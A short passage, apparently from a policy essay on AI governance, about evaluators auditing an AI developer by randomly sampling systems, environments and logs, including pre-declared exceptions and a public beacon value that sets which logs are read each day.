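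The compromise also requires the developer to prepare access to all 20 systems, even though the evaluator will examine only two. As with lost logs, the developer should have to declare before the draw any system that would be dangerous or very expensive to interrupt, and offer another way to check it. Sampling can also limit the exposure of trade secrets. GovAI notes that the environments used to train models are sensitive mainly when a company shares them in bulk, so a developer may agree more readily to share 20 randomly selected environments than all of them.

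Embedded evaluators have an advantage here because they have already been vetted and have company laptops and standing permissions. A beacon value published at 9 a.m. could determine which logs they read that day, and the developer would need no further notice.
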